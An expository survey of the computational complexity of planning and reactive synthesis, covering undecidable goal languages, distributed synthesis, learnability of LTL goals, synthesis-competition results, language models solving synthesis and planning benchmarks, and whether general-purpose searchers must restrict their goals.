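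How hard synthesis is depends on how users write their goals as well as on which goals they can write. Which language is harder can also depend on the task. LTLf+ is as hard as LTL for synthesis but harder than LTL when there is no opponent, because a formula such as ∀ φ requires the algorithm to check φ on every prefix. To do this, the algorithm has to follow a deterministic automaton, and a single state can take exponentially many bits to store. Aminof and colleagues proved that LTLf+ can express everything LTL can, but they did not give a translation. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) has since supplied one.

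A succinct language can still be useful inside a program. Syft, the first program for LTLf synthesis, translates its input into first-order logic and passes the result to Mona, a tool that builds deterministic automata. Mona's worst case grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, but Tabajara and Vardi report that Syft performed far better than translating the goal into LTL and using existing LTL synthesis tools. They attribute this partly to the way Mona builds the automaton in stages and minimizes it after each one.

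## Goals that no algorithm can handle in general

Synthesis for first-order goals can take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials, but there is an algorithm that eventually gives the right answer. Some extensions of the goal language or the world make the problem undecidable, which means that no program halts with the correct answer on every input. The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. Researchers show that a planning problem is undecidable by translating programs into planning tasks, so that a planner that always gave the correct answer would also solve the halting problem.

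Undecidability rules out a procedure that is always correct and always halts, however much time and memory it has. A procedure can still be correct whenever it halts but run forever on some inputs. It can also be made to halt on every input if it searches only for strategies up to a given size or accepts only a restricted class of goals.

### Counting without a limit

Numeric planning adds numeric variables, such as battery charge or parcels delivered, to the true-or-false facts. As *Novelty Heuristics, Multi-Queue Search, and Portfolios for Numeric Planning* (2024) defines it, conditions and goals can compare arithmetic expressions, actions can assign new values to variables, and a task can have infinitely many states.

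Very little arithmetic is enough to make plan existence undecidable. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a form of numeric planning in which each numeric condition involves only one variable and actions can only add constants. It cites a 2002 theorem by Malte Helmert that plan existence is undecidable even under these restrictions.

The proof translates abacus programs, which use a few counters that hold whole numbers, into planning problems. Suppose line 4 reads "if x is 0, go to line 9; otherwise subtract 1 from x and go to line 5". The line becomes two actions, one with the preconditions "at line 4" and "x = 0", the other with "at line 4" and "x > 0". The goal is "at the last line", so a plan exists exactly when the program halts. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, as Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s.

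Bylander's translation for STRIPS works similarly, but a STRIPS task has only finitely many states, whereas a counter can grow without limit. The goal is again a single fact, so the undecidability comes from the domain.

A planner can still try all plans of one step, then two, then three. It will find a plan if one exists, but may search forever if none does. Plan existence is decidable if the counters have fixed limits, since the number of states is then finite. It is also decidable without upper limits if counters can't fall below zero and conditions can only require a counter to be *at least* some number, because actions then can't test whether a counter is zero. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller gave an algorithm for this case in 1969.

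### Comparing values across time

Temporal goals can also refer to numbers. In LTLf over a first-order theory, conditions such as x < 2 or y < x replace simple facts. The theory specifies the kind of data and the available operations, such as whole numbers with addition.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use an example in which the environment chooses x and the system then chooses y at each step:

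G ((x < 2 → X (y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

If x and y are whole numbers, the environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2, because y would have to be strictly between 1 and 2. If fractions are allowed, the system can choose 1.5.

Although x has infinitely many possible values, only three cases matter here: less than 2, equal to 2, and greater than 2. In each case, a program can work out which combinations of y > 1 and y < x the system can make true. The result is an ordinary LTL goal over true-or-false variables. This method works because each condition involves values from a single step.

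Comparing values from different steps makes the problem undecidable in general. With addition, a formula can require x to be one more than its previous value, so it can describe a run of an abacus program. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (Winkler, 2025) cites a proof that synthesis over whole numbers is undecidable even if conditions can only compare variables with one another or with constants.

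Winkler gives a procedure that works for all such goals but may not halt. In one example, Alice runs a computing task in the cloud and wants tomorrow off. She must set a limit y today that will exceed tomorrow's use, and she assumes that use grows by at most 2 a day. Writing x⁻ and y⁻ for the previous values, the goal is

G (x ≥ 0 ∧ x − x⁻ ≤ 2) → X (y⁻ > x)

The procedure works backwards from success, as for LTLf, but it uses formulas to describe infinite sets of values. In the first round, it finds that Alice is sure to succeed on the next day if y > x + 2. In the second, it finds that she can always choose such a y today, and stops. For example, if today's use is 3, a limit of 6 is enough.

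If some strategy always succeeds within m steps, the procedure finds one by round m. But some achievable goals have no such m. Suppose the environment chooses a whole number u at the start, and a clock counts up from 0. The agent must copy u into y, keep it there, and continue until the clock shows y. Doing this always succeeds, but it takes u steps, and u can be arbitrarily large. Each round covers only slightly larger values of u than the last, so the procedure never finishes.

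Winkler proves that the procedure always halts for four classes of goals:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No comparisons across steps | the goal above about y > 1 and y < x |
| Fractions allowed, and conditions only compare variables with each other or with constants | x keeps rising until it equals y |
| Whole numbers, with equality, remainders and comparisons with constants, but no "less than" between variables | x eventually stops changing, and y is always divisible by 3 |
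| Chains of comparisons that link only a limited number of steps | x equals y until x rises twice in a row |

(The first and last classes also need a theory in which certain formulas with "for all" and "there is" are decidable, as they are for linear arithmetic.)

The procedure works on the second class because values can be fractions. The gap between two whole numbers can store a count, because only finitely many whole numbers fit in it. Between any two fractions there is always another, so only the order of the values matters, and a finite set of variables and constants can be ordered in only finitely many ways. Alice's goal belongs to none of the four classes, but the procedure still solves it in two rounds.

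An algorithm can sometimes also detect that no strategy guarantees the goal. Rodríguez and colleagues search for an environment strategy that forces a violation within k steps, and increase k if they find none. For the goal about y, they find the environment moves 1 and 2 at k = 2.

### Relating several runs to one another

An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so it can't express the requirement that what an observer sees must not depend on the secret. A display that shows "yes" leaks the secret only if it would have shown something else for a different secret, so testing for a leak requires comparing two runs.

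HyperLTL extends LTL with "for all runs" and "there is a run". Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties*, consider a system that receives decisions and must keep them secret until it gets a command to publish. If d is what the display shows and p is the command, the secrecy condition is

∀π ∀π′ (p_π ∨ p_π′) R (d_π ↔ d_π′)

Here π and π′ stand for any two runs. The operator R ("release") requires the display to be the same in both runs up to and including the first step where the command appears in either run. Given only the LTL part of the specification, a synthesis program produced a system that changed the display at every decision. With the secrecy condition added, it produced a system that stored each decision and waited for the command.

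HyperLTL synthesis is undecidable in general. The outcome depends on how a formula quantifies over runs:

| Quantifiers | Synthesis |
|---|---|
| Only "there is" | PSPACE-complete |
| One "for all" (the same as LTL) | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Any number of "there is", then one "for all" | decidable in triply exponential time |
| Only "for all", with ordered dependencies | decidable |
| Only "for all", in general | undecidable |
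| One "for all", then one "there is" | undecidable |

A formula with two "for all" quantifiers can make an output c depend only on an input a by requiring any two runs to have the same c until their values of a differ. It can likewise make another output d depend only on an input b. Finding a system that satisfies both requirements amounts to finding two separate components, one that receives only a and one that receives only b, and this problem is undecidable.

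Dependencies are ordered if the outputs can be arranged so that each may use at least the inputs that the previous one may use. For example, they are ordered if a display may use only public inputs and a motor may use all inputs. Hiding a secret from one observer therefore doesn't by itself make synthesis undecidable.

An algorithm can check whether a given finite system satisfies a HyperLTL formula. Synthesis is therefore also decidable when there are only finitely many candidate systems, as *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) explains. For formulas whose only quantifiers are "for all", Finkbeiner and colleagues search for systems up to a given size and for proofs that none exists.

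One test case for this method was an arbiter that had to treat two clients symmetrically. If both clients always make requests at the same time, a symmetric arbiter must grant both or neither, so it can't serve them one at a time. The program proved that the goal was unachievable, and found a solution once the arbiter had an extra input for breaking ties.

### Two components that see different inputs

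In distributed synthesis, several components must jointly satisfy one goal, although each sees only some of the inputs. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every LTL goal, whether such components exist, even when there are only two, each has its own input, and they can't communicate.

The proof makes the components write out the run of a Turing machine. Each component has a button. Whenever the environment presses it, the component must write the machine's next configuration (its tape, head position and control state), one symbol per step. Neither component can see the other's button. Provided the environment lets each configuration finish before asking for another, the goal requires the following:

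1. Each component's first configuration is the machine's starting configuration.
2. If the environment has always pressed both buttons together, the two components write the same configuration.
3. If one component has had exactly one extra press at the start, its configuration is the one that follows the other component's under the machine's rules.
4. If the presses continue, a halting configuration eventually appears.

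A component can't detect whether the other is at the same configuration or one behind, so its output must be correct in both cases. Rule 1 requires both components to start correctly. Rule 3 requires the second configuration of one to follow from the first configuration of the other, and rule 2 makes the other component's second configuration the same. The same argument applies to each later configuration, so both components must write the true run of the machine. They can then satisfy rule 4 exactly when the machine halts.

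The hardness proof for a single component limited the tape to 2^n cells because the formula had to find matching cells by their addresses. Here the two configurations appear side by side, so the formula compares only symbols written at nearly the same time, and the tape can be as long as necessary.

The information structure, not the goal language, makes this problem undecidable. Synthesis for the same LTL goals is decidable with a single component, even if that component sees only some of the inputs.

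Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe characterised the arrangements of components for which synthesis is decidable in 2005. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017) explain in *Symmetric Synthesis* that synthesis is decidable exactly when there is no "information fork", a pair of components that each have access to some outside input that the other can't read. A pipeline, in which only the first component receives outside input and each passes messages to the next, has no fork, so synthesis is decidable, but each additional component can add another exponential to the running time.

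Communication between components may not make synthesis decidable if messages can get lost. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study two processes that send each other all the information they have in every round. At least one of the two messages always arrives, but the sender gets no confirmation that its own message did. They prove that synthesis is still undecidable.

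Their proof stores the counters of an abacus program in this uncertainty. Each round has three possible outcomes (only one message arrives, only the other arrives, or both arrive), so there are 3^r possible histories after r rounds. These can be arranged in a line so that any two neighbours look the same to one of the processes, which must therefore act the same way in both. This lets a formula that constrains each history separately control the whole line. The proof represents a counter value c by marking a fraction 3^(−c) of the histories.

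Bollig and colleagues also determine which limits on message loss make synthesis decidable, provided a finite automaton can describe the limits. The limits must let the processes repeatedly reach consensus, meaning agreement on a common value, within a fixed number of rounds. For example, if messages from the first process always arrive, the second can adopt the first's value.

Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler point out in *Modular Synthesis of Reactive Programs* that even when the general problem is undecidable, a program can still list all finite-state systems and test each one. This finds a solution if a finite-state one exists, but a process with k states has about 2^(k²) possible transition relations, or about 33 million for k = 5. They therefore searched only for identical processes whose correctness can be proved one process at a time, and in about 17 minutes synthesized a resource-sharing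 protocol for 42 processes. Without these restrictions, they could synthesize protocols for only seven processes.

*Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner and Schewe, presents another option, in which a user splits the goal into one stronger goal per component and a program synthesizes each component separately. A suitable split exists whenever the original goal is achievable with finite-state components, but no algorithm can always find one or report that there is none.

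### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

So far the planner has had a correct description of the world. In reinforcement learning, an agent must learn by trial and error how likely each outcome of an action is. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask for which LTL goals a learning algorithm can guarantee a good strategy after finitely many trials. The limit is on the information the agent can get from those trials, so unlimited computing time would not remove it.

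Yang and colleagues study a guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a strategy whose chance of achieving the goal is within ε of the best possible, using a number of trials polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the goal.

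Even the goal "eventually be in room B" is not learnable. Suppose the robot stands in front of a door with two unmarked buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other locks it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Pressing the correct button repeatedly will eventually open the door with probability 1, however small p is. But until the robot has seen a press take effect, it can only guess which button is correct.

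The chance that at least one of N presses has an effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 trials if p is 0.01, and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. Because p is unknown, no number of trials is enough for every possible world. The goal "Never let the door lock" is unlearnable for the same reason.

The problem disappears when the goal has a deadline. If the robot has to open the door within 100 steps and p is 0.0001, even the right button succeeds only about 1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most about one percentage point. In general, differences too rare to show up in the trials have little effect before the deadline.

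How hard a goal is to plan for therefore does not determine whether it can be learned. "Eventually be in B" is among the easiest goals to plan for but is unlearnable. A complicated temporal goal with a fixed deadline is learnable, although the number of trials needed may depend heavily on the formula.

Goals without deadlines become learnable if the agent knows a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities in its world, because it can then calculate how many trials it needs. Without this knowledge, an algorithm can still return the best strategy it has found and a bound on how far that strategy may be from the best possible. Yang and colleagues note that this bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

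## What planners, synthesis tools and language models solve in practice

LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time on the worst inputs, but existing programs solve most benchmark specifications, often within seconds. Language models now solve many of them too, by writing a candidate system that another program checks.

### The synthesis competition

SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis programs, used 1,586 LTL specifications in 2025. Many belong to families that differ only in a parameter, such as the number of clients an arbiter serves. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of them (82%), and SemML solved 1,295. Duret-Lutz and colleagues, who work on ltlsynt, attribute the win to a technical defect in SemML.

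Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, explain that new specifications had triggered a crash that was trivial to fix. They ran an improved version and three other programs on the same collection (1,585 specifications by their count), with 30 minutes for each specification:

| Program | Decided whether a system exists | Solved, with a state machine as output | Solved, with a circuit as output |
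|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML 2.0 decided 89% of the specifications. All four programs solved 924 in under ten seconds, and none solved another 128, so the ranking depends on the remaining roughly 500.

A winning strategy often uses only a small part of the deterministic automaton, even when the whole automaton is doubly exponential. SemML therefore builds the automaton piece by piece and repeatedly checks whether the part built so far is enough to determine the winner. Each state's label lists the formulas that still have to hold, and a machine-learning model uses these labels to predict which moves to explore first. A bad prediction slows the search but can't lead to a wrong answer, because SemML still solves the game on the part it has built.

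Křetínský and colleagues describe the kinds of specification that SemML fails to solve, though they don't analyse the 128 unsolved ones as a group. ltlsynt decided 43 specifications that SemML 2.0 could not, and almost all of them follow one of two patterns. Some are arbiters for which the whole state space matters, so exploring only part of it doesn't help. Others have a solution that is obvious from the formula, for example that each output should copy a particular input. ltlsynt looks for such solutions before it builds anything, while SemML starts building an automaton that becomes extremely large as the number of inputs grows.

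The arbiters also show that finding a solution can be harder in practice than deciding whether one exists. ltlsynt can decide many of them but has trouble extracting a circuit, which is one reason its total is lower when it has to output a circuit.

### Checking a system and finding one

Model checking, which decides whether a given circuit satisfies an LTL formula, is PSPACE-complete, whereas synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Checking is easier because the circuit already fixes how the system responds to inputs, so the checker only has to search for one sequence of inputs that leads to a violation. This is the same search as for temporal goals in a predictable world, with the circuit as the world, inputs as actions, and the negated formula as the goal. Both searches need only polynomial memory and no determinization. Any path the checker finds is a counterexample, and if there is none, the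 circuit is correct for every infinite sequence of inputs.

Checking a candidate takes memory polynomial in its size, but some specifications have only very large solutions. If every realizable formula had a circuit of polynomial size, a program could guess the circuit and check it in polynomial memory. LTL synthesis would then be in PSPACE, which is impossible because PSPACE and 2EXPTIME provably differ. In the game about matching room codes, for example, a correct circuit for 20-bit codes needs about a million bits of memory. A hardware language can declare that much memory in one short line, but the checker then has to handle million-bit states.

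One candidate that passes the check proves that a solution exists, but failed candidates don't rule one out, because the next might work. To show that no system satisfies an LTL formula, a program can solve the whole game or find a winning strategy for the environment. Every unrealizable formula has such a strategy, and a model checker can verify it just as it verifies a system.

One way to show that a planning task in a predictable world has no plan is to give a set of states that contains the start state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. Describing such a set can take exponential space. An environment's strategy cannot serve as proof, because the task has no environment to act against the planner. If a language model fails to find a plan, the task may still have one.

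### Language models that write circuits

In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues gave all 1,586 competition specifications to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, both at their highest reasoning settings. They first removed comments, descriptions and the specifications' names, which might have hinted at the solution. For each specification, the model had to write a module in Verilog, a hardware description language. The module could be a system that satisfies the specification or an environment strategy that proves no such system exists. A model checker then had ten minutes to test the module. If the checker found a violation, the language model received the counterexample and could revise its module up to twice.

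| Model | Solved at the first attempt | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

With two revisions, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the specifications, which is 170 more specifications than ltlsynt solved in the competition. This comparison doesn't include SemML 2.0. Including its results with state machines as output reduces the lead to 76. The time limits and hardware differed, so the exact size of the lead means little.

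Of the 1,392 specifications that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 640 were realizable and 752 were not. The model solved more at the first attempt when it used more reasoning tokens (the text a model generates before its answer): 123 specifications with none, 911 with about 1,000 on average, and 1,392 with about 6,900.

One specification describes a detector that must signal when all 27 clients have finished a task, and then start again. The Verilog solution keeps one bit per client, signals when all the bits are on, and then clears them. The 27 bits have about 134 million combinations, but the module is only 18 lines long because a language model writing in Verilog can describe the pattern without listing the states. The module would look almost the same for 5 clients or 500.

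In many of the unsolved cases, the model checker ran out of time, so some of those modules may be correct. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) describe the failures in an earlier test in more detail. They gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable specifications, with medium reasoning and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. It had to write either in SMV, a language with variables and update rules, or in AIGER, which lists individual logic gates.

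| Outcome | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 229 | 150 |
| Ran out of tokens | 72 | 90 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violated the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

ltlsynt produced solutions for 396 of the same specifications. (*Natural Synthesis* lists GPT-5's result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes it look much worse than it was.) In AIGER, GPT-5 made almost as many syntax errors as it found solutions, so part of what the test measured was its ability to write in an unforgiving format. Schmitt and colleagues attribute their better results to Verilog, counterexamples, more reasoning and the inclusion of unrealizable specifications. They also used a newer model.

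They then asked the models for a single module that works for any number of clients. This problem is undecidable, and so is checking the answer, so they tested each module only for numbers of clients up to the largest in the competition. The models solved between 35 and 38 of 57 specifications on average by this test, though a module that passes could still fail for a larger number of clients.

In another experiment, Gemini wrote Verilog modules from descriptions in ordinary English. It wrote correct modules for about 32 of 57 descriptions when it wrote the Verilog directly, and for 30 when it first translated the description into temporal logic. On average, about 9 of the 57 translations were provably equivalent to the handwritten formula, 9 were provably different, and 13 had syntax errors. For the other 26, the equivalence check didn't finish within 30 minutes.

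### Language models as planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on ordinary reachability goals in predictable worlds. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest blocks-world tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files but could not use tools. A validation program checked their plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

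The researchers also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it prevents a language model from using the meaning of words such as "truck" or "drive".

| Program | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
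| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains despite the random names. For example, it identified the box-pushing game Sokoban from the structure of the rules. But it never recognised the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks than with normal names. Remembering the domains therefore can't explain most of its success.

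The results varied widely between domains. With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain with repetitive plans, where the best planner solved 38. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16, while LAMA solved 34.

GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps, but long plans aren't necessarily hard to find. In the blocks world, Gemini often started by putting every block on the table, as in Bylander's proof that this domain is easy. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes that some long plans in its own tasks repeat a simple pattern, while some short ones involve subgoals that interfere with each other.

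Names had a larger effect in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026). Renaming all the predicates in small blocks-world tasks, without otherwise changing the tasks, reduced the share of valid plans from 67.5% to 40%.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. Classical planners also do much better when the plan has to be as short as possible. All the language models in these tests have newer successors, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

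### Choosing among goals that conflict

When an agent can't guarantee every goal in its specification, such as all of a robot's errands, most synthesis programs report only that no strategy exists. In *Multi-Property Synthesis*, Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) instead take a list of LTLf goals and compute which sets of them the agent can guarantee together.

The obvious method solves a separate synthesis problem for each set, but 17 goals have 131,071 nonempty sets. Weinhuber and colleagues build a single game from the deterministic automata of all the goals. They add a true-or-false variable kᵢ for each goal i, which means that the goal belongs to the chosen set. Backward marking then starts from the condition

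⋀ᵢ (kᵢ → goal i holds now)

and continues as it would for a single goal.

Suppose a robot with three errands has to choose between two corridors. The left one lets it do errands 1 and 2, and also errand 3 if a certain door is open. The right one always lets it do errands 2 and 3. The robot can therefore guarantee errands 1 and 2, or errands 2 and 3, but not both 1 and 3. For the starting state, the method returns the formula ¬k₁ ∨ ¬k₃, which describes all six sets of errands the robot can guarantee, including the empty set.

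The problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete, because it includes ordinary LTLf synthesis. Weinhuber and colleagues report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude over trying the sets one by one, with pruning. In their table of representative cases, only the two smallest ran about 100 times as fast, and the older method solved those in under 0.02 seconds. In the other cases, the new method was between 1.6 and 13 times as fast. The largest, with 17 goals and about 100 million states, took 17 minutes instead of 47.

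*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) addresses specifications that an agent can't fully satisfy. On 1,145 unrealizable specifications from SYNTCOMP, its four methods each solved between 1,005 and 1,060 within five minutes per specification. Some timeouts occurred when the agent had to meet, for example, any 16 of 20 objectives, which can be chosen in 4,845 ways.

### Benchmarks and worst cases

None of these results contradicts a worst-case bound, because such a bound describes how the time or memory needed grows with input length, and a benchmark collection contains a fixed number of inputs. In principle, a program could solve all 1,586 competition specifications instantly by looking up stored answers. The bound also doesn't determine how long a formula has to be before synthesis becomes impractical.

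People choose benchmarks and design most of them, usually around a recognisable task such as sharing a bus or stacking blocks. Someone who specifies an arbiter probably has some idea of how one could work, so a solution with a short description is likely to exist. The formulas in hardness proofs, by contrast, encode arbitrary computations on an exponentially long tape.

Debnath and colleagues provide some evidence that planning benchmarks are unusually regular. They estimated each task's difficulty by adding up the steps needed for each goal while ignoring the facts that actions delete, a simplification that makes STRIPS planning easy if preconditions are positive. In three test domains, the estimate's ranking of tasks closely matched their ranking by shortest plan length, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. In the worst case, no fast estimate can rank all tasks correctly unless P =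 PSPACE, since it would have to separate tasks with a plan from tasks without one. But the tasks they tested were small, with shortest plans of at most 12 steps.

The share of benchmarks a program solves also depends on how many easy ones the collection contains, so adding a thousand small arbiters to SYNTCOMP would raise every program's score. Increasing the parameter within a family of benchmarks shows better how difficulty grows. When Schmitt and colleagues kept only the largest version of each of 57 families, the share solved by ltlsynt fell from 82% to 33%, while GPT-5.5 solved about 72% of these largest versions.

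## Whether a general-purpose searcher must accept fewer goals

GR(1) makes synthesis faster by excluding goals, which suggests that any fast searcher must accept only a narrow class of goals. A general-purpose searcher would then have to be slow, since by definition it accepts a broad class.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that definition in 2022. It doesn't specify how the search works internally. A program that lists whole plans and throws out the bad ones could qualify, and so could a person who plans a shopping trip by first finding a free hour and then picking the nearest shop. The process must be retargetable, meaning that its goal is an input that a user can change without changing the rest of the process. A retargetable process can also call itself on parts of a problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route to Sacramento and then for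 one from Sacramento to Seattle.

Wentworth adds that such a process only has to solve a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment, and not every problem with a short description, because that would be NP-hard. NP-hardness understates the difficulty, since STRIPS tasks have short descriptions and are PSPACE-hard, LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard, and planning with unlimited counters is undecidable.

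Bylander began his 1994 analysis of STRIPS planning by arguing that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so an intractable theory can't explain intelligence. He called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", which is planning by one program in many different worlds.

However, a creature could quickly solve most of the planning problems it meets even though planning in general is PSPACE-complete, because intractability is a property of a whole set of inputs and the creature faces only some of them. Bylander accepts that theories of this kind are valid when partial or approximate solutions are enough, but he sets them aside. His argument therefore rules out only theories in which intelligent creatures can solve every instance.

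### An older dispute about restricting languages

Researchers in knowledge representation had already argued over a similar choice. Their systems store statements about the world and answer questions about what follows from them. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued that correct answers become harder to compute as the language becomes more expressive.

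One of their examples is a database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A program can find out how many courses the department offers by counting the entries. Now suppose we add that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only one with an odd number. There must be three courses, but to reach that answer the program has to rule out csc149 and infer that csc148 is the third. An expressive language lets users leave facts unspecified, and the program then has to consider the possibilities. A robot that observes only part of the state has the same problem.

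Levesque and Brachman discuss three remedies and call them all "pseudo-solutions". Faster theorem provers help but guarantee nothing. A time limit guarantees an answer, but it may be "unknown". Restricting the language excludes some knowledge but lets the system compute exactly what the rest implies. Levesque and Brachman favour restriction for components that other programs depend on. A robot that needs to know where its umbrella is can't wait indefinitely, whereas a mathematician working on an open problem may be happy to wait months. The two don't consider good average performance sufficient, because nobody seems able to define an average question.

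Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that such restrictions make a system too narrow to be general-purpose. They had worked with NIKL, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy according to their definitions. If a definition couldn't be expressed in its language, users had to either enter the concept as an undefined term, which NIKL couldn't place by itself, or handle it outside the system. These workarounds still required the difficult reasoning. Something similar happens in GR(1) when a goal needs exponentially many extra variables.

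Doyle and Patil also note that NIKL was fast in practice, although its algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The worst case arises when every concept has a full definition, but most hierarchies contain many undefined terms. They recommend that users be able to interrupt slow queries, and that designers judge a system by its expected utility, which accounts for the value of its answers and the likelihood of each outcome.

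Whether a general-purpose searcher should accept fewer goals depends on how it is used. If other components have to wait for it and can't check its answers, it is reasonable to restrict the goal language in exchange for a guarantee. An agent that can stop its planner and try something else loses little by letting the planner attempt hard goals.

### Hard goals need not slow down easy ones

The worst-case time for a goal language is the longest time that a program takes on any goal of a given size. Adding hard goals to the language can raise this maximum without slowing the program on the goals it already accepted.

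De Giacomo and Rubin's algorithm accepts all LTLf goals and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. But for a reachability goal such as "be in room B", it takes time only polynomial in the size of the goal. The product of the domain and the goal automaton then has the same structure as the domain, with the winning states marked. De Giacomo and Rubin also cite experiments by Deian Tabakov and Moshe Vardi in which determinized automata, once minimized, were often no larger than the nondeterministic originals.

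A program can also combine two others, a fast one that accepts only GR(1) goals and a slow one that accepts all of LTL. It checks whether a goal has GR(1) form, which takes time proportional to the goal's length, and passes the goal to the right program. The combined program accepts every LTL goal and is about as fast on GR(1) goals as the specialised one.

This check considers only how the user wrote the goal. An LTL formula may be equivalent to a GR(1) specification without being written as one, and such equivalences can be hard to detect. For example, there were many competition specifications that Duret-Lutz and colleagues' program couldn't classify as obligations or non-obligations. A restricted language avoids this problem by making users write their goals in an easy-to-solve form themselves.

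### What a program for LTL has to give up

No program for reactive synthesis can have all three of these properties:

- It accepts every LTL goal.
- It always gives a correct answer.
- Its running time grows more slowly than doubly exponentially with the length of the goal.

This follows from the time hierarchy theorem because LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. It holds even if P = NP, although a program can have any two of the three properties.

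A program without the first property accepts fewer formulas, but not always fewer goals. GR(1) cannot express some goals at all. PPLTL+ can express every goal that LTL can, but some require much longer formulas.

Standard LTL synthesis gives up the third property. Any answer it returns is correct, but it may take far longer than anyone can wait. Users who stop it after 30 minutes in effect give up the second property instead, since they get no answer for the goals still unsolved.

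A program can give up the second property in several ways. It may search only for small strategies and report "don't know" if it finds none. A language model may propose a wrong circuit, but a model checker can catch the error, so the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. A program can also look for an approximate solution, such as a strategy that achieves most of the goals on a list.

Approximation doesn't always make a problem easy. In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, random values satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

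Wentworth's definition gives up the second property as well, since it requires success on a broad range of problems and allows plans that merely score well. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that computational limits on AI apply to guarantees across all inputs and don't make every instance unsolvable.

If the world is predictable, one program can have all three properties, because planning for LTL goals is then in PSPACE and exponential time is enough. The properties conflict only when a strategy must succeed whatever the environment does.

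### Heuristics for many goals

A fast searcher usually needs heuristics, which are rules or estimates that direct it towards promising plans. Although heuristics tend to be specialised, Wentworth argues that they depend a great deal on the environment but much less on the goal, so a general-purpose searcher would not need a new set for every goal. For example, a busy person can plan meetings, holidays and workouts by looking for a free slot first, and straight-line distance is a useful guide for road trips between most pairs of towns. He attributes this overlap between goals to the constraints they share, such as limited time and money. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, similarly points out that almost any long trip requires booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

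A searcher can also generate its own heuristics by relaxation, in which it drops some constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide. For example, straight-line distance is the length of the shortest path through a maze once the walls are removed. Planners that ignore deletions use the same idea.

Wentworth's claim fits reachability goals well. If the world is fixed, a program can in principle compute one table of reachable states and use it for every goal. The claim fails for temporal goals in the worst case. The earlier robot with two switches has only four world states, but its goals can encode any STRIPS task. Knowing how the switches work doesn't help with those goals, because all the difficulty is in the formula. Heuristics can be mostly independent of the goal only if the goals don't contain long computations. It seems plausible that errands and travel plans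 meet that condition.

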